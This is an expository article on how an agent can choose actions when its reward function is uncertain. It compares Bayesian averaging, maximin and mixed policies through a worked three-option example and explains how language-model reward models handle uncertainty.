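# Bayesian and worst-case decisions when the reward function is uncertain, and when they call for diverse actions

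## What it means not to know the reward function

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, a reward function scores each action, or each action in each situation, by how good it is. Standard methods start from a reward function and search for the behaviour that scores highest. Often, though, nobody can write down the right function, and the agent's designer has only a list of candidates, with or without a probability for each. The agent then has to act without knowing which candidate is right.

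Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing under this uncertainty. Under the expected-reward criterion, the agent picks whatever does best on average over the candidate reward functions. Under maximin, it picks whatever does best under the least favourable candidate. Minimax regret minimizes the most an agent could lose by not knowing the right function, and the soft-robust criterion balances the average reward against the average of the bad cases. In other proposals, the agent instead produces a set of options from which someone better informed will pick, or a policy trained so that its samples together cover the candidates. Proponents of these rules disagree on whether not knowing the reward function is in itself a reason to do several different things.

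A small example makes the differences visible. An agent must choose among three options, and two reward functions are in the running.

| Option | Reward under R1 (probability 0.7) | Reward under R2 (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are invented. A and B could be two readings of an ambiguous request, and C an answer that partly satisfies both.

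### Policies, returns and occupancy

The example involves one decision. Much of the literature concerns agents that make many, where each decision changes the situation in which the next one comes up. The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π says which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities. Its return is the expected value of

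r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

This sum mixes up where the policy takes the agent with what those places are worth. The occupancy measure pulls the two apart. For each state and action, u(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ of a visit. Each such visit contributes γᵗ r(s, a) to the return. If one collects the contributions by state and action instead of by time, r(s, a) comes out as a common factor, and, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write it, the return is a dot product:

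return of π under r = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

In an environment with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the steps have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that takes the first action a quarter of the time has occupancies 2.5 and 7.5. If the rewards for the two actions are 4 and 1, its return is 2.5 × 4 + 7.5 × 1 = 17.5. If the rewards are 0 and 2 instead, the return is 15, and the occupancies don't need to be recomputed.

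For a fixed policy, u does not depend on the rewards, so the return is linear in the reward function. The return under a weighted average of two reward functions is the same weighted average of the two returns. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this differently. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving these equations gives V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where the matrix T depends on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards R.

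Return is linear in the reward function only when the policy is fixed. The best attainable return is not linear, because the best policy can change with the reward function. In the table, the best option under R1 earns 10 and the best option under R2 earns 6, which average 8 with equal weights. Under the equal-weight average of the two functions, the options are worth 5, 3 and 3, so the best attainable return is 5.

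The return is also linear in the occupancies. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its occupancies are the weighted average of the two policies' occupancies. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s turns occupancies back into a policy, giving the probability of a in every state the agent visits. Brown and colleagues use this correspondence to turn the search for a policy into a linear programme over occupancies.

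### Where the candidates come from

People leave many kinds of evidence about what they want. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) lists language, demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, hand-written proxy rewards, and the state in which people have left their surroundings.

Demonstrations have the longest theory behind them. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual problem backwards: it starts from the behaviour of an expert and infers the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir gave the method a Bayesian form. One starts with a prior, that is, a probability for each reward function before seeing anything, and treats every observed action as evidence. The link between the two is a model of an expert who usually, but not always, takes the better action. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement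 Learning*, state it as

P(D | r) = ∏ [ exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)) ]

The product runs over the observed state-action pairs in the data D, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available to the expert in that state. Q(s, a) is the return under r from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The coefficient β measures how reliable the expert is. When β is near zero, the expert chooses almost at random, and when β is high, the expert almost never errs. The 2007 paper abbreviates the denominator to a constant, but it varies with the reward function, so it belongs in the calculation. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this likelihood by the prior and normalizing gives a posterior over reward functions.

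In the running example, suppose R1 and R2 start out equally likely and an expert with β = 0.1 chooses A once. The model gives that choice a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰·³), about 0.54, under R1 and about 0.24 under R2. The posterior probability of R1 is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or 0.69, close to the 0.7 in the table. With β = 1, the same choice would raise that probability above 0.99. The remaining uncertainty depends heavily on how much error the model allows the expert, and that amount is usually assumed.

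Human feedback for training language models usually consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the one they prefer. The standard model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula assumes the person perceives each response's reward plus random noise of a fixed size, and picks the response with the higher total.

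A designer may also write a reward function by hand and get it nearly right. Inverse reward design treats this proxy as evidence about the true function rather than as its definition. Different kinds of evidence can conflict. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words will assign high probability to one reward function, and a method that learns from her choices will assign high probability to another. At least one of these methods relies on a bad model of Alice, so the researchers propose that the agent fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions.

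### What the data leave open

Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons why a single best estimate of the reward can mislead. There are few demonstrations, and different reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, no matter how much data is available. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the second reason with a four-state problem in which the expert keeps returning to one state. The expert's favoured action there leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the expert's behaviour.

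Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed exactly how much of the reward function remains unknown when an observer knows the expert's policy perfectly. They assume the expert gives some weight to keeping its choices random, so that every action has a positive probability. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. For any assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

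An agent may head for a place because it is rewarded on arrival or because it is rewarded further on, and its movements look the same either way. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, shifts every policy's return from a given start s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), because the other added terms cancel along the trajectory. Behaviour therefore cannot reveal Φ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a version of this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Even less can be inferred from an expert who never errs and never randomises because, as Cao and colleagues note, a constant reward function makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour.

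Cao and colleagues prove that one can determine a reward function up to an added constant by observing experts who share it act under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments.

Ambiguity that remains after learning a reward function can be harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group reward functions that cannot be distinguished using a given source of data, and ask whether all the functions in a group lead to the same behaviour. They often do in the environment where the learning took place, but may not in a new one. If rewards can depend on the state that follows an action, a function that fits the old data perfectly can assign any expected reward to an action whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment.

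Comparisons also leave the reward function partly undetermined. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every outcome changes no probability. The scale is determined only because the model fixes the amount of noise. If people prefer one answer to another 73 per cent of the time, the model infers a difference of about 1, in units of that noise. If the noise can vary between responses, the scale is no longer determined. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards and all noise levels by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. To address this, they add a second kind of label, which records whether a response meets each of two quality thresholds, one low and one high.

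Without noise, comparisons between sure outcomes reveal little more than their order. A person with R1 ranks A above C above B, and would do so whether C were worth 3 or 9.9. Comparisons between gambles reveal more. If that person is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B, then C's value must lie three tenths of the way from B's to A's, and only the zero point and the unit remain undetermined. Skalse and colleagues draw the surprising consequence that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, since the frequency of mistakes reveals how large a difference is. They add that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on unlimited data.

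The comparisons must also link all the items together, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. If people compared A with B but neither of them with C, the data would not show where C ranks. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows a more serious problem. Suppose that a choice depends on the difference in reward, on how much attention the person gives it, and on a default leaning towards one option. Then for any reward function, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A Bayesian prior does not solve this problem, because the likelihood is the same for all these explanations and the posterior therefore keeps them in the same proportions as the prior.

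The missing constants and scales mostly don't matter for a single reward function, but they do once a decision rule compares values under one candidate with values under another. Adding 10 to every entry in the R2 column would not change the choices of anyone whose preferences are R2. But it would make A worth 10 under both functions, so R2 would no longer be the bad case for A. Multiplying the column by five instead would make B worth 30 there, which would shift any average over the two candidates towards B. Comparing values across the table's columns therefore assumes that R1 and R2 have a common zero point and scale, which choice data alone may not determine.

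### One unknown function, or many people

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 can mean that there is one right reward function and the agent has not identified it. They can also mean that there are many users, 70 per cent of whom have R1 and 30 per cent R2, in which case the only thing left to discover is which user is asking.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) writes the second case as a separate reward function for each type of user, and notes that a family of models that can explain every individual's choices may not be able to explain the population's. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest example. User A prefers a formal answer and user B a casual one, and a single reward function fitted to both scores the two answers almost equally, which suits neither user. If half the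 users value the formal answer 2 points more and half value it 2 points less, the first half picks it 88 per cent of the time and the second half 12 per cent. The pooled data then show an even split, the same as if every user were indifferent between the two answers.

Researchers therefore try to measure the two separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains several value estimates and treats the spread among them as a sign of too little data, and the spread among human annotators of the same action as a sign that the goal is ambiguous. *RewardUQ* (2026) focuses on the shortage of data and gives each predicted reward an upper and a lower confidence bound. More data should narrow these bounds, but it will not make annotators agree.

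A single person may also weigh several objectives against each other, such as speed and cost. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that comparisons, even rich ones, can recover the total but not the individual objectives. With three or more objectives, infinitely many different sets of them fit the same answers.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. They intend it to cover uncertainty about the objective, variation in human judgement, and a wish to keep a policy flexible for later users. One distribution can represent all of these mathematically, but the right action can depend on which of them it represents. If only one reward function is right, then either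 A or B is a mistake, and further evidence will push the 0.7 towards 1 or 0. If the figures are shares of users, A and B are each right for some users, and further evidence will move the figures towards the population's true shares. The average over the candidate reward functions is the same in both cases, but the value of asking a question first, or of offering both options, may differ.

### A posterior or an uncertainty set

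Some methods use no probabilities. They work with an uncertainty set, which contains the reward functions the agent considers plausible, and do not rank its members. Brown and colleagues report that many inverse reinforcement learning methods plan for the worst reward function consistent with the demonstrations, while Bayesian methods compute a posterior and then usually plan for its mean or its most probable reward function.

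A posterior holds more information and needs more assumptions. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so in practice a computer draws a list of sample reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability and weights the draws equally. In the running example, ten draws would contain about seven copies of R1 and three of R2. The prior matters most where the data cannot distinguish between reward functions, and no prior is neutral. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no view, a prior concentrated near zero when most states have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when there are a few valuable goals.

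An uncertainty set needs no prior, but it does need a boundary, and the evidence seldom determines where that boundary lies. Under the likelihood formula above, every reward function gives every observed action some positive probability, so demonstrations alone can't strictly rule any function out. Someone has to decide how improbable a function must be before it is excluded, and that decision can matter a lot. Suppose a third function, with a probability of one in a million, made A worth −1000. It would lower A's average by only about a thousandth of a point, but if the uncertainty set included it, it would count as fully as R1 and become the worst case for A.

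### A policy, a mixture or a set

An agent's designer can choose among three kinds of thing, and mixing them up causes much confusion. One is a single deterministic policy, which in the example commits the agent to A, B, or C.

A mixed policy picks at random among actions, or among whole policies, with fixed probabilities. Its expected reward under any candidate reward function is the average of its components' expected rewards, weighted by those probabilities. Under R1, an even chance of A or B has an expected reward of 5, but the actual reward is always either 10 or 0.

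A set holds several options, and someone picks one of them later. If that person knows the right reward function by then, the set is worth as much as its best member under that function. The set value is the average of this amount over the posterior. Under R1, the set of A and B is worth 10, twice as much as an even chance of getting A or B. All of this gain comes from the later choice, and it disappears if the person who picks knows no more than the agent did.

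One way to assemble a set of actions is to sample several times from a mixed policy, as language models do when they produce several answers to one prompt. Because the samples are independent, two draws from a policy that picks A or B with equal probability are the same half the time, which leaves only one option to choose from.

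## The case for averaging over the candidates and committing to one policy

Under the expected-reward criterion, an agent follows the policy with the highest average return over the posterior. In the running example, A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, C scores 3, and B scores 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the agent takes A every time the same choice comes up, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

### Why the mean reward function is enough

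Planning under a posterior looks harder than planning for a single reward function, because the agent seems to need every policy's return under every candidate. In fact it needs only the posterior-mean reward function r̄, which gives each state and action its average reward over the posterior. For a policy π with occupancies u,

E[return of π under r] = E[Σ u(s, a) r(s, a)] = Σ u(s, a) E[r(s, a)] = return of π under r̄.

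The middle step works because the occupancies don't depend on the rewards. The two ends are equal for every policy, so whichever policy maximizes one also maximizes the other. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007. An agent that will learn nothing more about the reward function can throw away the rest of the posterior and solve one ordinary planning problem. (If it could learn during the task, the rest of the posterior would matter again.)

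The result is stated in terms of an agent's loss, or regret, which is the best attainable return under the true function minus the return of the agent's own policy. The best attainable return doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimizing expected regret is the same as maximizing expected return. In the example, the expected regrets are 1.8 for A, 5.8 for C and 7 for B, which is the same order as before. The theorem as printed also covers any p-norm of the losses across starting states, but the proof supports only the state-by-state claim and weighted sums of the losses. When p is above 1, a policy that makes all its mistakes under the same candidate can beat one whose average loss is smaller in every state.

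No mixed policy improves on A. An agent that takes A with probability q and B otherwise scores 7q + 1.8(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. If two options tie for the top score, every mixture of them ties too, so randomizing doesn't change the score. With many states, there is still no gain from randomizing, because the mean reward function defines an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues cite Puterman (1994) for this standard result. In the linear programme over occupancies, some corner of the feasible region always attains the maximum, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

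Averaging over the candidates can lead to a different action than relying on the most probable one. Suppose A were worth −20 under R2. A would still be the best action under R1, the more probable function, but its average would fall to 1 and the agent would take C. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because posteriors over reward functions typically have several peaks, and the highest peak may not represent the rest. They also show that an earlier algorithm, by Ng and Russell (2000), amounts to picking the most probable function under a particular prior when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, their method lost less reward than that algorithm. The two methods also used different priors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

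### Savage's argument

The best-known argument that an agent should care about the average comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived averaging from conditions on preferences alone. His model has states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent ranks the acts.

Savage's axioms constrain this ranking without mentioning probability or utility:

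- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, those states make no difference to how the two compare. This is the sure-thing principle.
- Putting a better consequence in place of a worse one, in any state the agent takes seriously, improves an act.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
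- The agent is not indifferent between everything, and it can divide the states so finely that changing the consequence in one small piece never reverses a strict preference.

An agent that satisfies them ranks acts by the average of U(consequence), for exactly one probability distribution over states and a utility function U that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. (Infinitely many consequences require one more axiom.)

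To apply this here, we treat the candidate reward functions as states, the policies as acts, and amounts of reward as consequences. Two candidates are too few states to satisfy the last axiom, but we can always split them into more states by including the results of irrelevant coin tosses.

Most of the dispute is about the sure-thing principle, which worst-case rules violate. If one option earns 10 under R1 and another earns 3, and both earn 0 under R2, a maximin agent is indifferent between them because the worst case is 0 either way. If both earned 10 under R2 instead, the same agent would strictly prefer the first. Savage's followers see this change in preference as a plain mistake, because the two options earn the same as each other under R2 in both cases.

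People make choices like this too. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, many prefer to bet on an urn with a known half-and-half mix of colours over an urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn explains both preferences. The usual reply is that the axioms describe how people ought to choose, so choices that violate them are mistakes, like errors in arithmetic. This reply is convincing if the agent has grounds for its probabilities, but less so if 0.7 is only a placeholder.

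Two other assumptions matter more for reward functions. First, Savage's theorem requires each consequence to be equally good in every state. "Getting A" doesn't meet this requirement, since A is worth 10 or 0 depending on which function is right. "Getting 6 units of reward" meets it only if 6 units under R2 are as good as 6 units under R1. Second, the expected-reward criterion follows only if reward is already measured in units of utility, because the theorem gives an average of U(reward), and U need not be linear.

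### Wald's argument

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, rests on a weaker assumption. A policy is inadmissible if some other policy does at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one. Wald proved that, under suitable conditions, every admissible policy has the highest average reward under some weighting of the candidates, or is a limit of such policies. So anyone who avoids inadmissible policies acts as if they were averaging over the candidates.

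The running example shows why. Each option can be drawn as a point, with its reward under R1 as the horizontal coordinate and its reward under R2 as the vertical. A is at (10, 0), B at (0, 6) and C at (3, 3), and mixed policies fill in the triangle between them. C is inadmissible because a mixture of 30 per cent A and 70 per cent B matches its reward of 3 under R1 and has a higher expected reward under R2, 4.2 instead of 3. The admissible policies are those on the edge from A to B. At any point on the upper-right boundary of a convex shape, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights on R1 and R2 that make the point optimal. Here the weights are 0.375 for R1 and 0.625 for R2, with which A and B both score 3.75. The agent takes A if R1's probability is above 0.375 and B if it is below, and C is not the best choice at any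 probability.

With finitely many states, actions and candidates, the attainable combinations of returns form a convex shape with finitely many corners, and the theorem holds exactly. Infinite problems need extra conditions, such as the shape containing its boundary. The theorem also assumes that a mixed policy is evaluated by its expected reward under each candidate, which already involves a little expected-value reasoning.

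Wald's theorem supports averaging less strongly than its reputation suggests, because it doesn't require the weights to be the agent's beliefs. If an agent gives R1 a probability of 0.7 and still takes B, its choice is admissible, since B is best for some other weights. A worst-case planner's choice can be admissible for the same reason. The theorem rules out policies like C, but Savage's axioms are needed to tie the weights to the agent's beliefs.

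### When candidates are opposed

If a reward function r and its negative −r are equally likely, the mean reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues object that training on such a mean can't make progress, and demonstrate this with a small language model given two opposed rewards. They add that when the rewards conflict only partially, averaging often produces bland behaviour that doesn't score well under any candidate reward.

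Averaging has a good defense when the agent takes a single, final action. Suppose r and −r are equally likely, and X is worth 10 under r and −10 under −r, while Y is worth 0 under both. X and Y then both average 0, so if the rewards measure utility, the agent should be indifferent between them. If evidence raised the probability of r to 0.51, X would average 0.2 and the agent would always take it. A small piece of evidence is enough to settle the choice because the agent was indifferent before, even if always taking X looks rash.

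The reply is much weaker when the candidates stand for different users, whom an agent could satisfy separately if it could tell them apart. One remedy is to condition on the user before averaging. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that takes a few example comparisons as input along with the answers it scores. With more examples, its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. If such examples raised the probability of r from 0.5 to 0.9, the weighted mean of r and −r would be 0.8r instead of zero.

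### The scale of each candidate

Choice data may not determine the scale of a candidate's rewards, and the average depends on that scale. If every reward under R2 is multiplied by 4, B scores 0.3 × 24 = 7.2, A still scores 7, and C scores 5.7, so the agent switches to B. B overtakes A once the multiplier exceeds about 3.9.

A candidate's probability and its scale enter the average only as a product, so quadrupling R2 has the same effect on the choice of policy as raising its probability from 0.3 to about 0.63. If the units are arbitrary, they can therefore distort the choice even when the posterior is carefully estimated. Shifting a candidate's zero point doesn't change the choice, because adding 10 to every reward under R2 adds 3 to all three scores. Multiplying the whole mean by a positive constant doesn't change it either, as Ramachandran and Amir note.

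An obvious fix is to rescale each candidate so that its best option is worth 1 and its worst 0. A then scores 0.7, C 0.36 and B 0.3, whatever the original units were. However, the choice now depends on options nobody would take. Adding an option D, worth −40 under R1 and 0 under R2, stretches R1's range to 50, so after rescaling A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8 under R1. B's score rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.86 while A's stays at 0.7, so adding D changes the decision.

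Another approach is to divide each candidate's rewards by their standard deviation across the options. This makes the extremes matter less, but someone has to decide what counts as a separate option, because listing several near-copies of A changes the standard deviation. Both approaches also erase real differences in stakes. If the options differ trivially under one candidate and enormously under another, rescaling makes the two candidates matter equally.

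The scale of a language model's reward model usually comes from the noise in people's choices. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as a weighted sum of text features, with a Gaussian prior of fixed width on the weights and a fixed coefficient α that converts reward differences into preference probabilities. Doubling α and halving the prior's width would halve the rewards for all candidates alike and leave every preference probability unchanged. Within such a posterior, candidates with larger rewards imply more consistent choices, and averaging gives these candidates more influence. But people can also choose consistently on matters of little importance. If 99.9 per cent of people prefer a correctly spelt name, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of nearly 7 units, compared with 1 unit for a serious question on which they split 73 to 27.

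The amount of evidence can also affect the scale. Hong and colleagues penalize their model's deviation from a uniform prior, and relax the penalty as the number of examples grows. With the penalty's coefficient at 1, their formula for the optimum gives an observed preference a probability of 2/3 after one example and 17/18 after sixteen, which correspond to reward differences of 0.7 and 2.8. This caution about thin evidence is sensible, but it makes the size of a learned reward depend partly on the amount of data.

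The problem does not arise when every candidate estimates the same measurable quantity. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) concerns models that score each step of a solution by the probability that the final answer will be correct. If one candidate predicts 0.9 and another 0.4, both numbers are probabilities of success, and so is their average.

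### Unlikely disasters

Brown and colleagues give an example where averaging seems to lead to a reckless policy. Machines in a factory pass through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a long tail of very high possible costs, which grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior. The policy that is best for the mean of these functions never replaces anything, and it does extremely badly under a few of them.

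The standard defence is that the reward should already reflect how bad a disaster is. If losing 100 is more than twice as bad as losing 50, the reward function should penalise it more than twice as much, and the average will then reflect this. In the running example, let the utility of a reward r be 1 − e^(−r/2), so that going from 0 to 3 adds far more utility than going from 3 to 10. C's average utility is then 0.78 and A's is 0.70, so an agent that averages utilities chooses the safe option, C, without a special rule for caution.

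Under this defence, an agent with a curved utility has to plan with the full posterior distribution over rewards, because the mean reward no longer determines expected utility. It is also unclear whether anyone has measured the curve. Rewards inferred from noisy comparisons reflect how consistently people choose, and nothing guarantees that a reward of −100 is exactly twice as bad as −50. The defence works for utilities in Savage's sense, but the reward functions that agents are given may not be utilities of that kind.

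### How reward models for language models use the average

Bou and colleagues apply the criterion almost exactly as Ramachandran and Amir described it. They collected pairs of short completions, one from a model trained to avoid toxic language and one from the original model, and inferred a posterior over the reward that would explain the difference. They updated the posterior over several rounds of data, then used its mean as the reward for training the original model. Because their reward is linear in its weights, the mean reward is the reward at the mean weights. They report that this reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward, a toxicity classifier's score. The result is encouraging, but the posterior had already narrowed before they took its mean, so the experiment provides little evidence about averaging over candidates that still differ substantially.

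Training of this kind usually subtracts a penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward function, so the agent still needs only the posterior mean, but the best policy is now random. It picks each answer with probability proportional to the original model's probability times e^(r̄/β). If the original model chose evenly among A, B and C, and β were 2, the trained model would pick A 83 per cent of the time, C 11 per cent and B 6 per cent. This variety doesn't come from uncertainty about the reward, because the probabilities would be the same if the rewards were known to be 7, 3 and 1.8.

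Some recent models average preference probabilities instead of rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability that a person prefers one answer as an average over many possible values of the underlying rewards. Averaging probabilities can lead to a different choice than averaging rewards. In the running example, the averaged probability of preferring A to B is 70 per cent, and it stays there when R2 is multiplied by 4, because B was already almost certain to be preferred under R2. Averaging probabilities is close to taking a weighted vote, so the result is much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards and barely reflects how strong each preference is.

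Duan and colleagues trained their method on 40,000 comparisons using a small Gemma model. It reached 74.2 per cent accuracy on held-out data, against 68.8 for an ordinary reward model, and 83.6 against 70.3 on a separate set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Much of the gain may come from another feature of the method, which pushes most of the model's internal factors towards zero to discourage reliance on superficial cues such as length. An ensemble, which pools several ordinary reward models without this feature, improved on the single model by only 1.1 and 1.9 points on the two tests.

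Ensembles are the most common approach, according to *RewardUQ*. A typical ensemble consists of several small networks trained on top of the same language model. The mean of their scores is used as the reward, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. One term in the training loss keeps each network's scores centred near zero. Different zero points would not change the ranking by the mean, but they would look like disagreement between the networks.

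Under the expected-reward criterion, that standard deviation doesn't affect the choice of a final answer. Two answers with a mean reward of 5 are equally good, whether the networks agree on 5 or half say 0 and half say 10. Yet many of the systems that *RewardUQ* reviews subtract a penalty for disagreement or plan for a pessimistic estimate. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) even says the key advantage of Bayesian reward models is that they provide such a penalty. A strict averager could accept the penalty as a correction if the mean were known to be too high for unfamiliar answers. Otherwise, using the penalty sacrifices expected reward to protect against the candidates under which the answer is bad.

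## The case for planning against the worst candidate

An agent using the maximin criterion aims only to protect against the bad candidates. It scores each policy by its return under the reward function in the uncertainty set that is worst for that policy, then follows the policy with the highest score. In the running example, A earns 0 under R2, B earns 0 under R1, and C earns 3 under both. An agent that must commit to a single option therefore chooses C, regardless of the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

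The rule comes from Wald, who called it minimax because he worked with losses instead of rewards. In 1950 he described it as generally reasonable when a prior distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) quote this remark and derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did for averaging.

### Acting without a single prior

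Gilboa and Schmeidler start from Ellsberg's urns. They suggest that someone facing the urn with the unknown mix has too little information to form one prior, and so considers a set of priors. Being averse to uncertainty, this person values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest chance of winning a bet on either colour is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. It then makes sense to prefer the known urn whichever colour one bets on.

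In the version that appeared in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this behaviour from conditions on preferences. As in Savage's model, an act has a consequence in each state of the world, but here each consequence is a lottery, so an agent can mix two acts state by state. The main conditions are:

- The ranking of acts is complete, transitive and continuous.
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
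- If the agent mixes two acts, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state, their order doesn't change. This is certainty independence.
- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is uncertainty aversion.

An agent satisfies these conditions if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors, for some utility function. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

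Certainty independence is weaker than the classical independence axiom, which requires the preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any other act. A and B both guarantee 0, so a maximin agent is indifferent between them. If we mix each of them half and half with C, both guarantee 1.5 and the agent is still indifferent. If we mix each half and half with B instead, the first becomes an even chance of A or B, which guarantees 3, while the second is still B, which guarantees 0. The agent now prefers the first, because B yields reward exactly where A doesn't. Gilboa and Schmeidler see such hedging as a sensible reason for preferences to change, and note that the classical axiom rules this out.

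If the set contains every possible division of probability between R1 and R2, the lowest expected reward is the reward under the worse candidate, and the rule is plain maximin. If it contains only one prior, the rule is the expected-reward criterion. The theorem recovers the set from the agent's preferences and doesn't tie it to evidence, so two agents with the same data can satisfy every axiom and have different sets.

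### Ignorance and the list of candidates

Another argument for maximin is that its choice doesn't depend on how often a candidate appears on the list. This matters for agents with no probabilities, whose obvious alternative is to weight all candidates equally and average. With equal weights on R1 and R2, A scores 5 and B scores 3, so the agent chooses A. But suppose somebody lists R2 twice, in two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Each of the three candidates now has weight 1/3, so A scores 3.3 and B scores 4, and the agent switches to B.

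Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that this advantage has a drawback. Suppose options A, B and C have rewards (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) under three candidates, with no candidate more probable than another. When only A and B are available, the last two candidates are duplicates. Merging them leaves (2, 1) against (1, 2), so the agent should be indifferent between A and B. It should also be indifferent between B and C, because they differ only by a swap of two candidates. If adding an option never changes how the others compare, and indifference is transitive, the agent must also be indifferent between A and C. But C is better than A under the second candidate and equal to it under the other two.

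So no rule can simultaneously ignore duplicate candidates, treat candidates symmetrically, rank options consistently, and always prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Maximin fails the last condition because it ranks all three options equally, since each guarantees a reward of 1. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst rewards, then the third-worst, but its choices depend on duplicates.

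### Why the safest policy can be a mixture

C is the safest single option, but an agent that may randomize can do better. Let it take A with probability q and B otherwise. Its expected reward is 10q under R1 and 6(1 − q) under R2. Raising q increases one and decreases the other, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at q = 6/16 = 0.375. Taking A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625 guarantees an expected reward of 3.75. Giving C any probability would only lower this figure. (The guarantee concerns the average over the agent's own randomizing, and people disagree on whether that is real protection when the agent acts once.)

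John von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why 3.75 is the limit. It applies to a game in which an adversary picks the reward function to minimize the agent's reward. If neither side may randomize, the result depends on who commits first. An agent that goes first can guarantee only 3, by taking C. If the adversary goes first, its best choice is R2, and the agent responds with B and earns 6. By the theorem, this gap closes when both sides may randomize. The adversary can choose R1 with weight 0.375 and R2 with weight 0.625, the weights at which A and B tie. No policy can earn more than 3.75 against these weights, and the agent's mixture earns 3.75 against any weights.

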